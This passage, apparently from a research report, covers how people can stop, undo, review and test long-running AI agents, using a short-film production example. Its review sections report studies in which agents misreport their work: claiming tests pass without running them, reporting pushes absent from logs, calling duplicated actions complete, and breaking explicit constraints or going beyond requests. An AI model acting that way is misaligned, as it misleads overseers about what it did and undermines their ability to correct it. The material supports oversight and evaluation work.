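They also analyzed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so an agent restored to an earlier state would have repeated the mistake. In 34 runs, the system responded to the error, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but never completely removed it. A language model annotated the runs. None of the runs changed a shared or outside system, so the study offers no evidence on how well compensation works in practice.

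Research on undo of any kind is scarce. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found that 269 deal with retrieving stored information, but only 27 offer any rollback. They consider 27 almost certainly too high a count for the hardest case, reversing an effect on the outside world, because it includes works that only revert a stored fact or undo part of a workflow.

### When a retry does the job twice

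Undo is harder still if nobody knows whether the action happened. Suppose the harness requests shot 10 and the request times out. The generator may never have received the request, may still be working on it, or may have finished the clip but had its reply lost. Wang, Wen and colleagues warn that a missing reply is not evidence of failure, so a retry may duplicate the action.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) shows that checking before retrying doesn't always prevent an agent from duplicating an action. Li ran 25,930 test episodes with nine models on six simulated services, including billing, email and social media. When an action had gone through and only the reply was lost, frontier models instructed to act exactly once nearly always checked first, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. They duplicated it in 56% of episodes when the original request was still in progress,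 and in 74% when the network had delivered one request twice.

Li also proves that checking cannot solve the problem of a slow request unless there is a known limit on how long the request can take. Suppose a request has either vanished or will take effect in two hours. In both cases, the agent sees a timeout and finds nothing when it checks. An agent that always gets the job done must eventually retry if the request has vanished. It can't tell the two cases apart, so if the delay is long enough, it will also retry the slow request, and then the original will go through too.

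An *idempotency key*, a unique label on a request, avoids this. The service acts on each label at most once, so retrying a request with the same label doesn't repeat the action. When Li allowed a key on every action, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the retry.

The benefit was smaller in *UndoBench* (2026), where simple retries duplicated effects in 53.33% of trials and retries with idempotency protection did so in 45.42%. According to Wang, Wen and colleagues, keys can fail because the model writes each request afresh. If it words the retry differently, a key computed from the wording will also differ. It is safer for the harness to create the key, log it before the call, and reuse it for every retry. If the video generator doesn't accept keys, the harness can look for the job in the generator's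 records and ask the user before paying again.

The agent's self-report is no substitute for these checks. In 90% of Li's episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

### Repairing only what changed

If the harness has recorded dependencies, it can change the coat by replacing only the affected shots, without undoing everything or starting over.

*REVISE* (Qi, Wu et al., 2026) tested this approach on software workflows. The system records which parts of each artifact a step reads, whether to use their content or to decide what to do next. When the user changes something, the system uses these records to find all the affected work. It cancels affected steps that are running, holds back those that haven't started, and redoes finished ones that are still needed. Everything else continues or stays as it is. If the records are incomplete, the system redoes more work than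 may be necessary, up to a full restart. Before accepting a result, it checks whether the user has since changed anything else.

On two applications, REVISE made 56.0% and 40.6% fewer model calls than a full restart, and 43.6% and 31.3% fewer than redoing everything after the first affected step. In all 15,939 test runs, the outcome matched what a restart with the latest instructions would have produced.

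Some changes affect so much of the work that local repair saves nothing. Qi and colleagues read 30 messages that arrived while coding agents were working and found 20 real changes to the task. Only six of these seemed to leave a separate branch of the work untouched. They didn't choose the messages to be representative, but a filmmaker who changes the story's ending should also expect to redo most of the later work.

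For the coat, the repair could go like this:

1. **Save the current version and make the change.** The plain green coat becomes the current reference image, and the red one stays in the project.
2. **Follow the dependencies and mark what is stale.** Suppose the heroine is in finished shots 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8. The typed links from the red-coat image lead to exactly these five.
3. **Ask before replacing approved work.** The harness shows the five shots, the cost of redoing them, and any approvals or hand edits they carry. The user might keep shot 3 in red as a flashback, and the harness should record that choice so that it doesn't flag the shot again.
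4. **Regenerate.** The agent reuses each shot's prompt, camera settings and length, and changes only the coat. The harness keeps the old takes.
5. **Check the rest.** A comparison of file hashes can confirm that the other three shots are identical to before. The user should compare the new takes with the old ones for unwanted changes.

If the user agrees to redo all five, local repair compares with the alternatives as follows:

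| Method | Finished shots redone | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | All 8 | 8 × $4 = $32 |
| Redo everything from the first affected shot | 2 to 8 | 7 × $4 = $28 |
| Local repair | 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 | 5 × $4 = $20 |

Local repair saves $12 compared with a restart and leaves shots 1, 4 and 7 unchanged. Shots 10 and 11, which the agent hasn't made yet, use the new reference image at no extra cost. The user has already spent $32 and needs another $16 for the last four shots, so the film costs $68 in total with local repair and $80 with a restart. Both are over the $60 budget, and the harness should show this in the approval request in step 3. To stay within $60, the user could redo three of the five shots and leave the coat red in the other two.

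Local repair may not finish any sooner. If the generator can render all the shots at once, rendering five takes about as long as rendering eight. When Qi and colleagues replayed coding tasks, REVISE similarly did less work than redoing everything after the first affected step but took about the same time.

Dependencies that no link records are harder to find. Suppose the agent planned a green hedge behind the heroine in shot 10 because her red coat would stand out against it. The plan now needs a new background, but a link recording only that shot 10 uses the coat doesn't show this. REVISE handles such cases by also recording what each step read to make its decision. With a language model, however, the red coat may have been in the context for almost every decision, and a harness that counted all of these as dependencies would mark nearly everything stale. It seems better to record the few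 decisions in which the coat clearly mattered and have someone look over the new shots to catch the rest.

### When a retake runs longer

A repair can also cause further changes. Suppose every shot lasts six seconds, so the planned film runs for 72 seconds, and the music has a drumbeat on the cut to shot 8, at 0:42. The new take of shot 5 has the right coat but runs for eight seconds.

Shot 5 still starts at 0:24 but now ends at 0:32, so every later shot starts two seconds late. Shot 8 now begins at 0:44, two seconds after the drumbeat. The film now lasts 74 seconds, but the music stops at 72. Any subtitles or sound effects with fixed times after shot 5 also come two seconds early.

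The first pass was right to leave the music alone, because the music doesn't depend on the coat. But it does depend on the timing of the cuts, which depends on the length of each shot. The harness can detect a change in length if it compares each new take with the old one, records which properties differ, and follows the dependencies again from those properties. A retake that changes only the color leaves the music valid, but one that changes the length makes the timeline stale, which makes the music stale too.

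There are several ways to fix the timing, and the choice is partly a matter of taste:

- Trim the new take to six seconds. This costs nothing and leaves the rest of the film alone, unless the best moment is in the last two seconds.
- Take two seconds out of shots 6 and 7. The drumbeat then meets the cut again and the film is back to 72 seconds, but two shots that were fine have changed.
- Keep the longer take and adjust the music to fit the new cut.

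The agent can propose the trim as the default because the trim is free and easy to reverse. It shouldn't shorten other shots or rewrite the music without asking, since the user approved only a new coat.

### How animators revised single elements

*AnimAgents* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, November 2025) gives some idea of how professionals respond when they can revise one part of a project at a time. The researchers first interviewed 12 animation professionals about their pre-production work. One said that after revising something from an early stage, they often had to redo everything from scratch because the new material no longer matched.

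The researchers then built a system in which a lead agent assigns work to four specialized agents, for ideas, scripts, design and art. The results appear on separate boards for ideation, scripting, design and storyboards. Each result is a block made of elements, such as one character design or one story beat. The user can select an element and ask the system to change only that element, and the system keeps earlier versions. A Stop button returns the agent to its state before the current request.

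Sixteen professional animators used both AnimAgents and a single agent that ran on the same language and image models. They rated AnimAgents significantly better for revising outputs (p < .05) and for coordination, consistency and overall satisfaction (p < .01). They also finished about 13% faster with AnimAgents. One participant compared using it to working with layers, because they could edit one part and leave the rest unchanged.

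The rating for full creative control did not improve significantly (p = .06). With 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement, but the animators also explained why they doubted they had full control. The lead agent sometimes misunderstood requests, and one person who asked for a key promotional image received a character design instead. When participants tried AnimAgents on their own projects, 69% preferred it to their usual AI tools for the sense of control.

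The comparison can't isolate the effect of revising single elements because AnimAgents also had separate boards, version histories and more agents. Users of the simpler system could also already select and revise individual images. The work stopped at storyboards and still images, so the study didn't test repairs to a finished cut.

AnimAgents was weakest at carrying a change through the rest of a project. When a character design changed late, the system switched back to the design stage but didn't update earlier story decisions, so someone had to fix them by hand. It kept a version history within each board, but links between boards were harder to trace. A harness with full dependency records could have listed the affected story decisions, though the animator would still have had to choose which to rewrite.

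## Reviewing a long run after the fact

A user who comes back to a finished run usually starts with the agent's own summary. For the film, it might read, "All 12 shots are finished, the coat matches throughout and the music is in sync." The user has to decide how much of this to believe and what to check first. The studies of this problem cover coding and web agents, and nobody seems to have tested how people review a finished creative run.

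### What the agent's summary leaves out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' final reports with the logs in a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims.

Their first measure, *omission*, is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

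omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions in the log)

The average was 0.906, so the reports covered about 9% of what the agents did. For the second measure, *recoverability*, a language model read only the report and tried to list the types of action in the log. It scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

These numbers overstate the problem. Each claim can match only one action, so "I generated all 12 shots" would count as covering one shot and omitting eleven. A report that mentioned everything would also be as long as the log. It matters more to a reviewer that omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a thin report is weak evidence that a session went badly.

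About a third of the claims described outcomes, such as "All tests pass." In one session, the agent made that claim after searching the test files but never running them. In another session, the agent reported pushing its changes to the shared repository, but the log contains no push. "The coat matches throughout" would be similarly unsupported if the agent never compared the shots with the reference image.

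Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how common such claims are. They had a model judge whether the log supported each claim, and it rejected 35.3% of them. They then judged 99 of the claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model had accepted 67% of these, but they accepted only 36%. Agreement was low (Cohen's kappa was 0.185, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), so they drew no conclusions from the 35.3% figure. The model erred in the agent's favor 37 times and against it seven times. Any review tool that uses a model to check an agent's claims could have the same bias.

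### Reports that drift back toward the plan

The same study tested whether reports describe what the agent planned instead of what it did. For 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report, the researchers reduced each of the three to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how much of the report R appears in another sequence X:

C(R, X) = LCS(R, X) ÷ |R|

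LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed, and |R| is the number of steps in the report. With P for the plan and L for the log, the *repair index* is

repair = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

A positive value means that the report resembles the plan more than the log. Suppose the film agent plans to draw the coat, generate a shot, compare it with the coat, and export it. The agent actually draws the coat, generates the shot twice, and exports it, but reports that it drew, generated, and compared. All three reported steps are in the plan but only two are in the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

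The median index was zero, and the index was positive in 38.7% of sessions, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55), and in the sessions where they departed most, the reports usually did resemble the abandoned plan more than the log.

Part of this rise comes from how the index is calculated. If the log contains every planned step in order, any steps the report shares with the plan are also in the log, and the index can't be above zero. Its highest possible value increases as more planned steps are missing from the log. The finding is therefore suggestive, but weaker than the correlation makes it look. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also point out that it doesn't show that agents mean to mislead anyone.

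They connect the result to the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that plans are a resource for action but don't control it. In this view, much of the appearance of having followed a plan comes from people reconstructing events afterward. Critics replied that plans do control action and that departures from them are exceptions. Agents make the question easier to study because they write down both the plan and the later account.

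The agents in these sessions abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. How far they departed from the plan was unrelated to whether the developer later had to correct their code. A film agent that drops a planned street scene because an earlier take already sets the mood may have made a good decision. The interface should let the user see the change without presenting it as an error.

### What developers object to

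For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A model extracted and classified 16,118 of these, and two experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine. The episodes took seven main forms. The film examples in the table are invented.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | What it might look like in the film |
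|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Adds a hood after the user said "no hoods" |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Takes "make her look warmer" to mean a thicker coat |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Reports a comparison it never made |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Builds a title sequence that crashes the player |
| Misunderstood the project | 11.6% | Treats the old red coat as the current one |
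| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Recuts the ending while fixing a collar |
| Made a malformed command or tool call | 2.9% | Orders a clip length that the generator doesn't offer |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one episode can take several forms. About 90% of episodes made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. Only 9.3% were visibly resolved in the conversation, and in nine out of ten of those, the developer had to correct the agent explicitly. Misalignment became less common overall between September 2024 and April 2026, but misreporting and broken constraints made up a growing share of it.

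The study could count only problems that a developer noticed and mentioned to the agent, so it misses false reports that developers believed. The 22.6% is therefore a share of complaints, and the share of all reports that are false could be higher or lower. The data include 5,785 sessions from the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

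### Why longer traces don't solve the problem

If the summary is unreliable, one possible remedy is to show the user everything the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested this and some alternatives in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

The first study appears to draw on the same sessions as the Magentic-UI study described earlier. Participants could read every step and look through screenshots, but they still missed small errors that changed the result. In a task comparing aquarium passes with daily tickets, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed. Most participants found the trace wordy or repetitive. One said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

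The second study tried three shorter displays of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked its phrases to screenshots, and a *specification* listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of these differences.

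Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. But an agent can visit the right sites in the right order and still copy the wrong price, and a summary of its steps does not show the mistake. For the film, the summary "drew the coat, generated the shots, checked the colors" would look just as reasonable if shot 10 had come out blue.

For the third study, the researchers combined a specification and the full trace in one interface. It showed whether each requirement was met, unknown or contradicted, and linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using this interface for four and a plain trace for the other four.

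| Measure | Plain trace | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance, and with so few people even the time saved is uncertain. The rise in confidence is worrying because it was largest when people had missed an error. The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed. They had added the marks by hand, following the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met still got one. A review page for the film should avoid this by basing its marks on the log or a separate check.

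### Defects that pass every check

People can test code as well as read it, but they can still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a *visible defect* that made the supplied checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it had a *silent defect*, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

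Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% by task, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. A detection rate for the visible defects would mean little, because participants couldn't hand in a task until its checks passed.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than trust the checks, but what they did was often too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. One silent defect made a billing program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

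The researchers traced where each attempt failed. In 40 cases, participants tested something that the task's requirements made risky. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 of these cases, but overlooked the defect in five of them even with the evidence on the screen. They recognized what the evidence meant in the other 30 and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more defects without such a test.

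Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions did. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain some of this improvement.

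A film can have silent defects too. The subtitles may come from an old version of the script, or the music license may forbid commercial use. Watching the film from start to finish, like rerunning the supplied example, won't reveal these defects. Someone has to compare the subtitles with the current script and read the license. A review page can help by suggesting the comparison and showing the subtitles and script side by side.

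### Tying each claim to its evidence

Three systems from 2026 try to make long runs easier to review by linking what an agent claims to what it did. They differ in when they make the links and how much a reviewer can do with them.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) builds the links from a recorded session. The system first copies the session's messages, tool calls and results without interpreting them. A model then groups these records into pieces of work and connects them with typed links, such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can follow the links from a claim back to the original records.

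In one of the paper's two case studies, an agent added a function to a Python library and tested it successfully. It then looked at how existing functions handled missing data, added a safeguard and ran another test. Its final message mentioned one passing run, but the graph showed which test covered which behavior. For the film, a graph like this could show that the claim "the coat matches throughout" is based on comparing only four shots.

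The case studies show that the method can work, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether it helps reviewers. They also warn that the model's groupings and links can be incomplete or wrong. Given how lenient the model was in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, a reviewer should be able to open the record behind every "supports" link.

Another approach is to have the agent cite its evidence as it writes. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a model that answers questions about images with the help of tools. Every sentence in its answer comes with a record that names the tool call, the relevant part of the result, and whether the sentence quotes, condenses or draws an inference from it. A verifier then gives each record a score:

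v = v(call) × v(source) × v(relation)

Each factor is 1 if its check passes and 0 if it fails. The checks are whether the call exists, whether the cited material is authentic, and whether that material supports the sentence in the stated way. A single failure makes the product zero. During training, an answer earned a reward only if it was correct and every record passed.

On 2,550 test questions, the trained model answered 78.2% correctly, compared with 70.9% for the same base model trained only to use the tools. It also made 30% fewer tool calls. TRACER shows that citing evidence doesn't have to make an agent worse at its task. However, a language model did some of the verifying, and no human reviewers took part. A valid citation also doesn't prove that the agent relied on that evidence.

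A harness could use the same kind of record without the training. It can check the log to see whether a call exists and what it returned, so only the third factor requires judgment. But one part of TRACER's reward would suit creative work badly. It favors answers that cite a larger share of the tool calls made, which discourages calls that support nothing in the final answer. In the film, drawing the hooded coat supported no final claim, but it helped the user discover that they didn't want a hood.

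Of the three systems, only HANSEL has been tested with users. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) first examined 96 web tasks and found that agents took about 12 steps per task, only three of which mattered for checking the answer. HANSEL uses a model to pick the pages that matter and opens them as live web pages, with the agent's search terms and filters in place and the evidence highlighted. If the agent looked for apartments in the wrong city, the user can correct the city on that page. About 80% of the pages HANSEL picked were relevant, and it found about 86% of the relevant ones.

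Fourteen people then checked eight answers, half of which were wrong. They checked four with HANSEL and the other four as ordinary chat answers with source links. They could read the agent's steps in both cases.

| Measure | Answer with source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a correct answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct answers, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct answers when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
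| Confidence (out of 7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The time saving was statistically reliable, but the overall difference in accuracy was not. As in the trace study, confidence rose much more clearly than accuracy. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, not whether it had taken them correctly. Participants knew that researchers were watching and wanted correct answers, so they probably checked more carefully than they would at home.

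### A review page for the 12-shot film

These findings suggest a layout for the film. Suppose the user raises the budget to $70 in the evening. They ask the agent to redo shots 2, 5, 6 and 8 with the green coat, keep shot 3 red as a flashback, and finish the film overnight. By morning the agent has made nine new takes, including a second take of shot 10, and total spending has reached $68. The review page could then have four parts:

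| Part of the page | Entries for the film | What the user can open |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | No hoods: contradicted in shot 11. Green coat outside the flashback: checked in 4 of 6 shots. Length of 72 seconds: met. Budget of $70: met | The frame with the hood; shots 10 and 11 beside the approved coat; the generator's bill |
| Assumptions made | It rains in shot 12, though the brief mentions only "a sad ending". The agent trimmed the new shot 5 from eight seconds to six | Shot 12; both lengths of shot 5 |
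| Changes since the last look | Replaced: shots 2, 5, 6 and 8. New: shots 9 to 12. Unchanged: shots 1, 3, 4 and 7 | Old and new takes side by side |
| Claims with no supporting action | "The music is in sync": the log contains no check of the music against the final cut | The music and the cuts on one timeline |

The claim that the coat matches throughout appears under requirements because the log partly supports it. "Checked in 4 of 6 shots" is more useful than a check mark or a warning because the user then knows to look at shots 10 and 11. Problems and unknowns should come first, and requirements that are met can share a single line.

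The harness can fill in the list of changes most reliably, because it only has to compare the current versions with those from the user's last visit, which needs no model. Software can also measure the film's length and add up the cost. Finding a hood takes a vision model, and the page should label the result as a model's judgment. The assumptions come from the guesses the agent recorded while it worked, so the page will omit any guess the agent didn't record.

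The last part is the hardest to get right. A model has to split the summary into claims and look for actions that support them, and it may accept weak support. So the page should show the supporting action next to every claim, letting the user see when "checked the music" means only that the agent opened the file. A claim about an outcome needs an action that checked that outcome, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend. For example, generating shot 10 from the green coat doesn't establish that the coat came out green.

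The evidence for these ideas is uneven:

| Idea | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Requirements with links to evidence | Tested on web questions with 12 people, using entries written by hand; no clear gain in accuracy and more confidence in wrong answers |
| A list of assumptions | Part of the same test, so its separate effect is unknown. Tang and colleagues traced 44% of misread intentions to gaps in the developer's instructions |
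| Opening the evidence in place | Tested on web tasks with 14 people by Zhang and colleagues; faster, with no reliable gain in accuracy |
| Changes since the last look | Untested; some users of Magentic-UI asked to see more clearly how a revised plan differed from the old one |
| Claims with no supporting action | Untested with reviewers; Kim and colleagues show that software can link claims to actions |

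Applying any of this to films is an inference, because all the tests used tasks with a right answer. No one can tell from a log whether rain suits the ending. Zhang and colleagues suggest that for matters of preference, useful evidence might include the choices an agent faced and the alternatives it considered. If the agent also sketched a dry version of shot 12, the page should show it next to the rainy one.

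The film is only 72 seconds long, so it makes sense for the user to reduce the risk of false confidence by watching all of it before reading the agent's summary or seeing any check marks. The user can then compare their own opinion with the review page. This wouldn't work for a website with two hundred pages, where the user has to rely on the review page to choose what to open.

Participants in the third trace study wanted to change the agent's assumptions and have the change take effect. The film's recorded dependencies make this possible. If the user changes "rain" to "dry" and asks to remove the hood, the harness marks shots 11 and 12 as stale. Redoing them would cost $8 and bring the total to $76, so the page should prompt the user to raise the budget again before the agent starts.

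## Testing whether a system can be inspected and steered

A studio needs its own test of whether an agent's stop button, undo function and review page are reliable, because in a demonstration the vendor chooses when to use each one. The test should have pass marks set in advance and enough trials to support a conclusion. The evidence on how to build one comes from several fields. The benchmarks below cover creative work, but the data on planted defects come from coding, and the most detailed study of the cost of oversight used medical audits.

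### What creative benchmarks already score

Some benchmarks from 2026 examine how a creative agent works as well as what it makes. *VAHBench* (2026) gives different harnesses the same generators and analyzes the video, audio and trajectory of each run. *StudioBench* (2026) reconstructs a workflow graph from the dependencies between artifacts to trace where results came from, but doesn't score the graph. It also describes two narrower benchmarks: DramaChain Bench, which evaluates the stages of a short-drama pipeline, and Determine, which assesses operations in a predefined production graph. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026), professional creatives grade ideation, mockup and refinement separately, because an early idea should be promising but doesn't need to be polished.

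These benchmarks mostly measure how well an agent works, not how well a person can control it. Wang and colleagues compared 18 representative test protocols for agents that make things. All 18 score the finished artifact and five explicitly score the trajectory, but only three test anything about the system beyond its ability to do the task. One of the three, *AgenticVBench* (2026), tests reliability over repeated runs on video post-production tasks by 20 industry experts.

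The other two test control. On Mr. Dre, a benchmark for written work, later revisions damaged 16% to 27% of the content or citation quality of earlier drafts. AuthorBench, which *MUSE* (2026) introduced, has 1,584 tasks, each a single edit to a 3D room. It includes 4,752 checks that an edit preserved what it should have, and reports a preservation rate and an unintended change rate. A studio could use similar measures for a film, but it will probably have to build its own tests for stopping a run and restoring a checkpoint.

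### An acceptance test

The test below has six parts. The pass marks are suggestions for a small studio and don't come from any standard.

| Part | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Time from the stop command to the last effect in an outside record | No new action in 299 trials; within 10 seconds, every effect has ended or the harness lists it as pending |
| Changing course | Success after a mid-run change, compared with runs that had the full brief from the start | At 95% confidence, a drop of less than 10 percentage points |
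| Local edits | Share of unaffected artifacts left identical | All of them in 59 edits, with every affected artifact marked stale |
| Logging | Share of actions in outside records that also appear in the log | All of them, for every tool, including calls that fail or time out |
| Restoring | Share of checkpoints that come back complete | 59 of 59 |
| Reviewing | Share of planted defects that reviewers find within 20 minutes | 37 of 60 |

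The tester should time a stop from outside the harness, because Khan found software that reported runs as cancelled while their tools kept working. Suppose the tester presses stop at 14:00:00 and the harness shows "stopped" a second later. The harness fails if the video generator's records include an order for shot 10 placed at 14:00:03. If the order was placed before the stop and the clip arrives at 14:02, the harness passes as long as it listed the clip as pending.

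To test mid-run changes, the tester can plot the success curve SR(k) from Zou and colleagues, but should compare it with runs that have the complete brief from the start. If 45 of 50 runs succeed in each group, the 95% upper bound on the drop in success rate is about 9.9 percentage points, which just passes.

Evaluators should count crashes separately. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 25 of 58 runs in one public collection, a content filter had cut off the lead agent and the harness had then printed a final answer that no agent wrote.

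The tester must also check the affected artifacts, because a harness that ignored every edit would still leave the unaffected ones identical. When the coat changes, shots 1, 4 and 7 should keep their file hashes and shots 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 should become stale. The tester should list the affected shots by hand, because a list from the harness would omit any shot whose dependency on the coat it had not recorded.

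To test logging, the tester could compare the log with outside records, such as the generator's bill and the mail server's records. In one trial, the agent should try to call the generator from its own script. To test restoring, the tester compares the files, the brief and the user's approvals with saved copies, then lets the agent take one more step. The restore has failed if, for example, the restored project has a red coat and the agent asks for a green one.

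### How many trials are enough

Suppose the tester presses stop 30 times and it works every time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 trials, p is 9.5%. The button could therefore fail almost one time in ten, and the test would still have a 5% chance of missing it. To find how many trials a given bound needs, solve for n:

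n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a 1% bound this gives 298.1, so the tester needs 299 trials without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound. A test that allows one failure needs 473 trials for the 1% bound. The tester has to choose between these designs beforehand, because adding trials after a failure until the results look good invalidates the bound. If the developer repairs the harness, the count starts again.

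Testing 299 stops with real renders at $4 each could cost $1,196. A fake generator that waits three minutes and returns an old clip costs almost nothing and can record every order it receives. A few dozen trials with the real generator should follow, because it may handle cancellation differently.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and drawn from the situations that matter. Pressing stop 299 times during the same render is little evidence that stop will work while an approval prompt is open. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to deploy, groups repeated runs of one case rather than counting them as new cases.

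### Planting interruptions

The tester should choose the moments for interruptions at random before the run starts. Choosing only by clock time would favor slow actions. If the film has 12 renders of three minutes each and 108 other calls of two seconds each, all run one after another, about 91% of random times fall during a render. Choosing half the moments by clock time and half by action number interrupts more of the short calls. The tester should also add known weak points, such as two actions in the same step, a half-written project file or a helper agent at work.

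Every system should receive the same messages at comparable points. A few messages, such as "Looks good so far", should require no change. Otherwise, a harness that restarts the film after any message might score well on adapting to changes.

### Planting defects

To measure whether people can find problems, the tester needs to know where the problems are. *Code4Scene* (2026) gives agents a corrupted copy of a 3D scene that people had assembled, with views of the original as a reference. A tester can adapt this method for human reviewers by damaging a copy of a finished film and keeping the original as the answer key.

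Each defect should break a written requirement, so that nobody can dismiss it as a matter of taste. Examples are a hood in shot 11, subtitles from an old script, and a claim in the agent's summary that doesn't match the log. A second person who knows where to look should confirm that each defect is detectable. Some films should have no planted defects, because a reviewer who flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

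In the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the original fault typically entered 18% of the way through, or around call 22 in a film with 120 tool calls. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure. A realistic test would therefore plant a false fact early, let the agent build on it, and leave the contradicting evidence in the log for the reviewer to find. The runs came from question answering and programming, so the numbers are only a rough guide for creative work.

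*Looks Fine to Me* shows that the choice of defects, their order and the reviewers all affect the results. Some of its defects were far easier to find than others, so two systems can be compared only on the same set of defects. Half the reviewers should see each defect in one system and half in the other, and nobody should see the same defect twice.

Participants in that study found 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but an obvious defect evidently puts people on alert for a short time, so the order of tasks should vary between reviewers. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The reviewers should resemble the people who will use the system.

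A reviewer who never finds a defect has no finding time, so averaging only the successful searches makes inspection look faster than it is. It is better to report the share of defects found within 5, 10 and 20 minutes, along with the false alarms on films without defects.

If the 60 results are independent, the pass mark of 37 gives 95% confidence that reviewers find more than half of such defects. If ten people look for six defects each, the results are not independent, so the tester should calculate the uncertainty from differences between reviewers.

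### Confidence, control and authorship

In the earlier studies, people's confidence was a poor sign of whether they had found the defects, so asking reviewers how confident they are would be a much easier test but a less reliable one. A pass mark based on confidence or satisfaction would also reward a developer for adding reassuring green check marks.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 on average for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed another, the rating was 0.93 points higher for the one they caught. But people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others. The question may help reviewers notice when they have been less careful than usual, but it can't replace measuring their detection rate.

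A creator's sense of control is worth measuring in itself, since people may stop using a tool that makes them feel like spectators. Evaluators should ask about control and authorship separately, because PaCC's users reported more agency but slightly less authorship. AnimAgents improved its users' ratings for revision without a significant gain in full creative control.

Users can feel more or less in control than they are. One user may feel in control because they like the film or because the screen is full of settings, even if the agent ignores half of them. Another may feel powerless after choosing from the agent's suggestions all day, although the agent carried out every choice. In Yan's experiment, the group that blocked the least overreach felt about as much in control as the others.

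The tester can measure both felt and actual control by giving each user ten changes to make, such as lowering a camera or removing the rain. After each change, the user rates how much control they felt, and the tester checks whether the change took effect without altering anything else. As a stricter check, the harness could secretly ignore one setting for some users. If their ratings don't fall, the ratings are a poor measure of actual control. The tester should tell these users afterward that the setting was ignored.

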